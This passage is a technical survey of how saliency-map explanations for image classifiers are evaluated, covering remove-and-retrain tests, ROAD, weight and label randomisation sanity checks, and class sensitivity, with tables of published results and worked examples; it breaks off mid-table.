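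Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 per cent on clean images to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images with 90 per cent of the pixels replaced reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

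### Removing pixels and retraining

This result motivated remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Hooker and colleagues computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They did this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels replaced, training five networks at each level. If the map found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. The network's unfamiliarity with altered images should no longer explain the fall, since it was trained on them.

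They used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. The table gives percentage accuracy after removing the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both rows use plain gradients as the underlying map.

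| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

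Lower is better here, so the gradient did worse than random guessing on all three datasets, at this removal level and every other. Yet plain gradients do well on tests that randomise the model's weights. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random either, despite needing 15 maps per image.

However, these gradients were signed, so pixels with large negative slopes ranked last. Gradient maps usually rank pixels by absolute size. Removing the top 90 per cent of a signed ranking leaves the pixels with the most negative slopes, which may also be informative. Hooker and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. On ImageNet, networks trained on only the top 10 per cent of the signed ranking reached 67.63 per cent accuracy, and networks trained on only the bottom 10 per cent reached 66.75. Both did better than networks trained on a random 10 per cent, which reached about 63.6. When Hooker and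 colleagues squared the gradients, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, the maps did slightly better than random. The often-repeated finding that gradients are no better than chance therefore applies to signed gradients, while the squared gradients give weak support for Assumption (A), which is about magnitude.

VarGrad, which succeeded when its top pixels were removed, did poorly when only those pixels were kept. Its top 10 per cent gave an accuracy of only 53.38 per cent on ImageNet, ten points below a random 10 per cent, so the pixels whose removal does the most damage are evidently not the best ones to keep.

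### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah and colleagues argue that ROAR alone can't test Assumption (A), because the assumption compares high-ranked pixels with low-ranked ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, makes that comparison directly:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy using only the top k% of pixels − accuracy using only the bottom k%

The researchers trained a network and ranked each image's pixels by the absolute size of their gradients. They then made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k per cent of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom k per cent, with the rest set to zero. They trained a new network of the same design on each dataset. DiffROAR is the test accuracy of the network trained on the top pixels minus that of the network trained on the bottom pixels. If these accuracies were 50 and 60 per cent, DiffROAR would be −10 points, and the assumption that pixels with larger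 gradients matter more to the prediction would have failed. A random ranking should average zero. They tested values of k from 5 to 100 per cent, with five runs for each.

For ordinarily trained networks, the outcome depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two-hidden-layer perceptron | Positive at every k below 100% |
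| Fashion MNIST | Two-hidden-layer perceptron | About the same as random for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. On the last two datasets, the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better than those with the largest, the opposite of Assumption (A). This difference between datasets could come from either the images or the networks, because the perceptrons were tested only on the simpler datasets and the ResNets only on the photographs.

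Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger attacks raised the scores further. On SVHN at k = 10 per cent, the robust perceptrons scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary one. Shah and colleagues got similar results without retraining, though these varied more between network designs, especially when few pixels were left.

### The new network is not the one being explained

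Retraining removes one confound but introduces another, because ROAR and DiffROAR measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while the map is supposed to explain what the original network did. Shah and colleagues rely on evidence that networks of similar design tend to learn similar classifiers. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the gap and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

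The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose two features are exact copies of the label and the model uses only the first. A map that highlights the first feature is faithful. But if we remove that feature and retrain, the new model will use the second and lose no accuracy, so the map will look worthless under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several removal levels will reveal a sudden drop once all the copies are gone. That drop shows that the features were redundant, but not which one the original model used.

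Hooker and colleagues show on artificial data that retraining can change how good a ranking looks. They fitted a linear model to inputs with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label. All 16 contained the same noise value, scaled by a fixed amount for each feature. They then tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

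But the original model does use the uninformative features. The best linear model gives them weight because they reveal the shared noise, which it can subtract from the informative features. Removing them without retraining brings the noise back and makes the predictions less accurate. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features. So ROAR correctly showed where the information lay, and the test without retraining correctly showed which features the original model relied on. Someone who wants an explanation of a particular model needs the second result.

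### The shape of the mask

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* noted in 2019 that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much this matters. Their simplest example is a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the test removes it and leaves a hole on the same side. The new network learns to predict the class from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

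They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask provides about the class beyond what is already in the masked image. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

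On CIFAR-10, a network trained on masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for the most revealing maps, compared with 85 per cent for networks trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues proposed a method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), that makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise. They checked whether eight explanation methods ranked in the same order when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels first and when it removed the lowest-ranked first. With a fixed fill value and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, which means almost no agreement. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated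 Gradients, for example, was last of its group in one test and first in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

The new fill also made retraining mostly unnecessary. The rankings of methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked were. Without retraining, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. The test also uses the original network, so the objection about explaining a different model no longer applies.

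ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random masks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. When 90 per cent of the image was removed, retrained networks scored 61.95 per cent with the scattered mask and 5.33 per cent with the rectangle. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so alike that the scattered pixels that remain preserve most of the picture. Neither mask contained any information about the model, but the rectangle would count as an excellent explanation under ROAR.

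This casts some doubt on the good scores of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues observed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so their scores may come partly from finding the object and partly from removing compact regions. DiffROAR has the same problem, because its two sets of pixels are the same size but may not be equally scattered.

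Song and colleagues also blurred maps before running the tests. Blurring doesn't use the image or the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR scores to the level of Grad-CAM's. These improvements are weaker evidence against the tests than the random rectangle result, because averaging can make a noisy ranking more usable without adding information to it, while the rectangle has no noise to remove.

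### How much the replacement changes the ranking

Two studies from 2026 varied what replaced the removed pixels while keeping the explained models fixed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven kinds of saliency map on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The transformer divides each scan into patches and combines them using learned weights called attention. The study removed patches in four ways. Three set the patches to an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth blocked them from the attention calculation, so no replacement was needed.

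The table gives deletion areas for a random ranking and four of the methods, and lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the other two new methods combine gradients with attention weights.

| Ranking | Extreme dark | Extreme bright | Darkest in scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
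| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the best two methods in every column, and they swap places by margins well within the uncertainty. The ranking of methods therefore seems to depend less on the replacement than Poolpol and colleagues conclude, who call the dependence strong. The replacement has a large effect on how much better the maps do than a random ranking. With the extreme dark value, a random ranking does almost as well as the best map, so that test could hardly separate a good explanation from a useless one, whereas the gap is large with attention blocked.

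Averaging the maps over all three diagnoses had a larger effect. Poolpol and colleagues did this to make the maps comparable with methods that ignore the class, and it raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512. The study covers one model on one task. That model was right on only 57 per cent of test scans, though a map can still be faithful to a model with moderate accuracy.

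In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) found much larger reversals. Their method, adversarial information masking, attacks a copy of the input strongly enough to bring the model's accuracy down to about chance, then copies values from the attacked version into the selected features. They compared this with replacing the features with zeros and with ROAD-style interpolation, on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings (electrical activity of the brain), without retraining. Across six kinds of input feature, the explanation ranked most faithful under the new method was never the one ranked most faithful under either of the other two.

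The choice of replacement matters more for some data than for others. For images, the disagreement was between Grad-CAM and a close relative of it, whose scores differed by at most 0.02. The effect was much larger for audio spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. Hsieh and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy after replacing the lowest-ranked features and accuracy after replacing the highest-ranked, scaled so that a random ranking should score about zero. The signed gradient had the highest score of any method with interpolation, 0.657, but scored 0.003 with adversarial replacement, no better than random.

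Their image results also show that the mask's shape matters without retraining. When they set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, Grad-CAM's compact patches did no more damage than random pixels, with scores of 0.762 and 0.763. Integrated Gradients, which usually highlights scattered pixels, scored 0.843. Scattered black dots probably disturb an ordinary network more than a single black patch does. After retraining, the compact patch does more damage, as Song and colleagues found.

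Hsieh and colleagues argue that adversarial replacement is less biased because it generally gave random rankings scores closer to zero. Its highest-first and lowest-first rankings also agreed best in 30 of 48 configurations, although interpolation did better on all three ImageNet networks. But the attack follows the model's gradients, and for small changes the harm to the prediction from altering a set of pixels is roughly proportional to the sum of their absolute gradients. The test therefore tends to reward maps that resemble absolute gradients. Such maps scored best on both kinds of audio input, though on images Grad-CAM and its relatives beat the gradient methods. To the extent that the changes are small, the test measures local sensitivity rather than contribution to the prediction.

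### Testing a single image

ROAR and DiffROAR do not score individual images, because each measures the accuracy of networks trained and tested on thousands of masked images. Rong and colleagues also designed ROAD to measure fidelity across a dataset, which they distinguish from fidelity on a single example.

A deletion test can be run on one image with the original model. If graying out the highlighted region lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the edit caused the drop, but the cause could be the grey patch itself rather than the loss of the region's content. To check, someone could move a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and try several kinds of fill. If the probability falls only when the patch covers the highlighted region, and does so with every fill, the patch itself is an unlikely explanation.

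The test can also count against a map. In BlockMNIST, blanking the highlighted null block left almost every prediction unchanged. But a region can support a prediction without being needed for it. Suppose the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and it drops to 0 only when both are 0. Insertion, which starts from (0, 0) and restores features, shows that either feature alone is enough to raise the output to 1. Even together, the two tests can't distinguish a map that ranks x₁ first from one that ranks x₂ first, since both produce the same curves.

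## Whether a map depends on what the model has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues keep the image the same, replace the model's weights with random numbers, and check whether the map changes. Removal tests instead change the image and keep the model. The weights contain everything a network has learned from its training data, so a map that stays the same after they are replaced can't be explaining anything the network learned, however sensible it looks.

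The argument applies to any explanation method. Every method ignores some changes to the model or the data, and Adebayo and colleagues propose rejecting a method for a task if it ignores a change that matters to that task. For example, someone looking for a bug in a model needs a map that depends on the weights. The gradient of the linear model 2x₁ − x₂ meets this requirement because it consists of the weights, but an edge detector doesn't because it uses only the image. The test doesn't require choosing values to replace missing pixels or having a correct map to compare with, and anyone with access to the weights can run it on a single image.

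### Randomising the weights

The cascading form of the parameter randomisation test works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
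4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In the other form, the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others with their trained weights. This shows whether a map depends more on the layers near the input or on those near the output.

Adebayo and colleagues ran both forms on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised its layers in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

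They used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version ranks the scores with their signs, and the other ranks their absolute sizes. The third measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps. For windows with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance s, it is

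SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c)(2s + d) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c)(v₁ + v₂ + d))

where c and d are small constants, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. The fourth measure uses histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map, and correlates the histograms of the two maps. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise. All four averages were within 0.005 of zero, so a clearly higher value means that two maps really are alike in some way.

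### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the network's learned ones, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized, and barely changed when any single layer was randomized alone.

The researchers found the same problem with an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained on the task and one with completely random weights.

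Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the measures that ignore sign also stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, as expected, because with a random output layer a feature is as likely to lower the class score as to raise it. On Inception v3, the signed correlations for these two methods coincided with those for the plain gradient, so they differed from it only in how much of the unsigned pattern survived. A heat map that shows only absolute values therefore leaves out the sign, which is the part of these explanations that depends most on the model.

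SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are listed as passing, but their results are less clear than that suggests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the SmoothGrad map changes a lot but ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector, not like noise. Grad-CAM maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as the maps from the two failing methods did. Large blank areas might explain this, since two blank windows have an SSIM of 1 regardless of the rest of the map.

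The published results distinguish between methods more than the group's first account did. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations across several methods. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* with Integrated Gradients maps of MNIST digits as a network became random. Below each map they printed the sum of its scores, which by completeness tracks the change in the logit. The group's later paper rescales every map to the same range before comparing them, so its measures can't detect a change in the sum. Adebayo and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect how people perceive the maps, which is true when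 a heat map is shown without its scale.

Sarpong and Commey call passing both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Even the gradient maps that highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST depended on training, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights can't classify anything. The label randomisation test instead compares two networks that have both learned their training data:

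1. Shuffle the training labels so that they no longer match the images.
2. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95 per cent.
3. Compute maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.
4. Measure how similar the two sets of maps are.

A neural network trained on random labels can memorise them and reach the required training accuracy, but it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels, its maps can't depend on how the images relate to their labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If shuffling the diagnoses doesn't change the explanation, the explanation doesn't show what connects a scan to its correct diagnosis.

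They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input again changed mainly in sign and kept the digit's shape. Someone who saw a 0 neatly traced in a map would probably conclude that the network had recognised a 0, when it had only memorised arbitrary labels.

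### Why the outline survives

Adebayo and colleagues give two reasons why a saliency map can still show the object after the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones. One applies to methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel values, such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors and found that the two products were similar even when the vectors were very different, because both products contained the same photograph.

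Six invented pixels are enough to show the effect:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Gradient, random network | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

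The two gradients have little in common, and the rank correlation of their absolute sizes is −0.25. Multiplying both by the pixel values puts their absolute sizes in exactly the same order, which raises the correlation to 1. The signed correlation is only 0.06. The effect is especially strong on MNIST, where the black background scores zero.

The other reason applies to convolutional networks, and it affects even the plain gradient. Consider a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let a be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. Only active units pass on a slope, so the gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

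∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l each running from −1 to 1

The pixel's brightness doesn't appear in this formula. Once the filter is fixed, the gradient depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In an evenly lit area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some of the units are in a different state, so the gradient changes.

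The same thing happens with a row of pixels and a filter of three weights. Suppose each unit computes 0.5 times the next pixel, minus 1.1 times its own pixel, plus 0.2 times the previous pixel, and the row is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The weights add up to −0.4, so the units on the flat stretches are off. Only the fourth unit, just before the jump in brightness, is on, with a value of 0.41. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0.2, −1.1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which marks the edge although the network has learned nothing. A filter would mark no edges if its weights all had the same sign, but only about one random 3 × 3 filter in 256 has such weights.

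Adebayo and colleagues derive the principle only for a single convolutional layer, but they suggest that a similar one may hold when many layers are stacked. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites other evidence that random convolutional networks preserve much of the image. In an experiment on MNIST, features from a random network with three hidden layers were enough for a test error of 2 per cent.

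Neither reason explains why guided backpropagation fails. It doesn't multiply by the pixel values, and its maps change less than the plain gradient's do. The cause is its altered backward pass, which Nie, Zhang and Patel had earlier found to partly reconstruct the input image.

### How edges pass for evidence

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had failed. They also blanked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again. The new maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full image.

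Edges mislead viewers because they tend to fall on the parts of an image that a person would expect a classifier to use. In a sharp photo of a bird, the strongest edges are along the outline, beak and eye. The edge detector's output therefore looks like a good explanation of the prediction, even though it has nothing to do with it. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. In the X-ray example, a radiologist could find the map entirely reasonable, and the random network's map just as reasonable.

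### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to networks that draw a box around each object and name it. They randomised the weights of three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each. They used SSIM and also scored the random networks' maps by eye on six properties, such as whether the map looked like an edge detector's output or contained a regular pattern. A score of 7, the highest possible, indicated the greatest sensitivity to randomisation.

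| Detector | Guided backpropagation | With SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. A simpler explanation for guided backpropagation's perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 is that this detector has no ReLU units, so the method's altered rule never applies and it returns the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random networks produced checkerboard patterns, which kept SSIM high even though they had shifted across the image.

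The scores come from only 15 images, and it isn't clear what score counts as a pass. Padmanabhan and colleagues first report that every method passed the weight test on every detector, but in their conclusion they count only EfficientDet-D0 as passing. For the label test, they trained an SSD detector on pictures of marine debris labeled with random classes and distorted boxes. All the methods produced different maps for this detector than for one trained on the true labels, though for some objects only the intensity and texture changed. They recommend running the tests separately for each class.

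### Full randomisation on ImageNet-S

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives figures for a wider range of methods. The study compared maps from trained networks with maps from randomised copies on 565 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. It used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and one transformer, ViT-B/16. The table shows the rank correlation of absolute scores, then the HOG correlation.

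| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.233 / 0.214 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 / 0.069 | 0.020 / 0.072 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 / 0.868 | constant map | 0.131 / 0.867 |

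These results largely agree with those from 2018. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps retain little of their original pattern, while Integrated Gradients maps retain more, especially the outlines. The ε-rule of LRP, which is closely related to gradient × input, behaves like Integrated Gradients.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding groups of image regions and recording the output. Its two figures differ greatly because it first divides the image into regions that follow the edges in the photograph. Changing the weights changes the regions' scores but not the borders between them. On the randomised ResNet-50, hiding regions no longer affected the output, so the map was uniform.

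The "full" randomisation did not change the normalisation layers or the part of the transformer that computes the queries, keys and values for attention. Some of the similarity, particularly on ViT-B/16, may therefore reflect the learned weights in those parts.

In *Playing the Network Backward*, one of the study's own methods, a form of LRP, kept the highest rank correlation on ViT-B/16, at 0.454. The study represents each backward calculation as a distribution over paths through the network, and compares these distributions as well as the maps. After randomisation, the paths differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the paths were added up into one score per pixel. The study acknowledges that such a map is still inadequate for debugging. Ranking images by how much their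 paths changed also gave almost no indication of how much their maps changed, with correlations no larger than 0.19 in absolute value.

### How similar is too similar

The choice of similarity measure can decide whether a method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a failure, but their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the last two entries in opposite orders.

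SSIM can also be the only measure that detects a change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested a new variant of LRP. SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56, but neither the rank correlation nor the HOG measure detected the change. The plain gradient's rank correlation in the same test was 0.416, well above the 0.013 after full randomisation, perhaps because the earlier layers still had their learned weights.

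If randomisation reverses every sign in a map but changes nothing else, the signed correlation is −1 even though the pattern is identical. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applied the cascading test to game-playing networks. To account for sign reversal, it compared each original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

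Random noise is a very low standard for comparison, since maps of photographs may resemble each other for many reasons. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 study, used two more informative reference points. The lower was the correlation with the map of a different image of the same class, and the upper was the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 output layers. If a map's similarity to the original stays close to the upper value after randomisation, the map doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

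Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, randomised all the weights of a weather-forecasting model five times and compared the trained model's Integrated Gradients maps with those of the random models. The trained model's maps differed more from the random models' maps than those did from each other, so training had changed the maps more than a new set of random weights did. The result also held for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient × input did about as well.

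Lucatelli and colleagues contrast this with the poor reputation of Integrated Gradients in randomisation tests. However, they kept the signs when comparing maps, and Integrated Gradients also did well in 2018 when similarity was measured with signs. They avoided rank correlation because most of the model's inputs have almost no effect on any one forecast, and the many scores near zero would have made the maps seem more similar than they were.

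## Whether a map depends on the class being explained

A classifier computes one logit for each class, so a photograph has one saliency map per class. If the photograph contains a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps should each explain their own logit. A method is class-sensitive if its maps differ when the logits depend on different parts of the image. *CASE* (2025) points out that randomisation tests, which compare maps across models, do not show whether maps differ between classes within one model. This can be checked on a single image with one extra backward pass.

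### When two maps should differ

A common measure, defined in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), is the similarity between the maps for the model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. Lower similarity is better. On VGG-16, *There and Back Again* (2020) found that Grad-CAM's maps for these two classes were negatively correlated. Comparing these classes is an easy test because they usually have little in common. *CASE* reports that many activation-based methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM, give nearly identical maps for different classes. This may be because Grad-CAM adds up the same activation grids for every class and changes only their weights.

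A correct method can produce similar maps for different classes. The logits for two dog breeds may depend on the same fur and ears. In a two-class model whose dog logit is always the negative of its cat logit, the two gradient maps are exact opposites, so heat maps of their absolute values are identical even though both gradients are correct. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of time-series classifiers, adds that low class sensitivity may mean the classifier never learned separate features for the classes. High sensitivity can also mislead, because a method that drew fresh random noise for each class would score very well.

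### Near-identical maps for a cat and a dog

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) made two maps of one photograph for VGG-16, one explaining the class "Persian cat" and the other "King Charles spaniel". They used LRP α1β0, a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the total absolute difference between them was 0.000371.

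They tested a range of methods that change the backward pass, using 200 images for each result. The networks were a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet.

| Method | What it passes back | Do later layers affect the map's pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | Positive and negative contributions together | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Changes relative to a reference input | Yes |
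| LRP α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Positive contributions only | Hardly |
| LRP α2β1 | Twice the positive share minus the negative share | Hardly |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Signals weighted by estimated patterns in the data | Hardly |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Only signals above a cutoff | Hardly |

The random-logit test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The two maps had an SSIM very close to 1 for the methods that failed, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

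Their own measure, cosine similarity convergence, shows where the class information disappears. They replaced the relevance scores at a late layer with random numbers, passed these back by the method's usual rule, and repeated this with different random numbers. At each earlier layer they computed the cosine similarity between the two results. A value of 1 means the starting numbers can affect only the scale or sign of the map. Five random vectors for each image gave 1,000 paths. Every modified method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99. All-positive scores tend to raise cosine similarity, but this effect seems too weak to explain the results, since the median for α1β0 on the six-layer network was above 0.999999.

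Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code behind the 2018 randomisation tests. The bug kept the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. Without the bug, guided backpropagation still fails because it gives the same map when the last layer is random, but the claim that its maps never change was too strong.

Researchers could easily have missed the problem because most images in the standard collections show a single object. A map that outlines the only object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no evidence for another class.

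### Why positive-only rules lose the class

In matrix form, the α1β0 rule is the basic LRP rule with negative contributions set to zero:

r(below) = Z · r(above), where Zᵢⱼ = max(zᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(zₖⱼ, 0)

As before, zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j. No entry of Z is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The map for a class is the matrix product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ applied to a starting vector that picks out the class.

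Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix:

A = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

Let "cat" start from (1, 0) and "dog" from (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog | Difference in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
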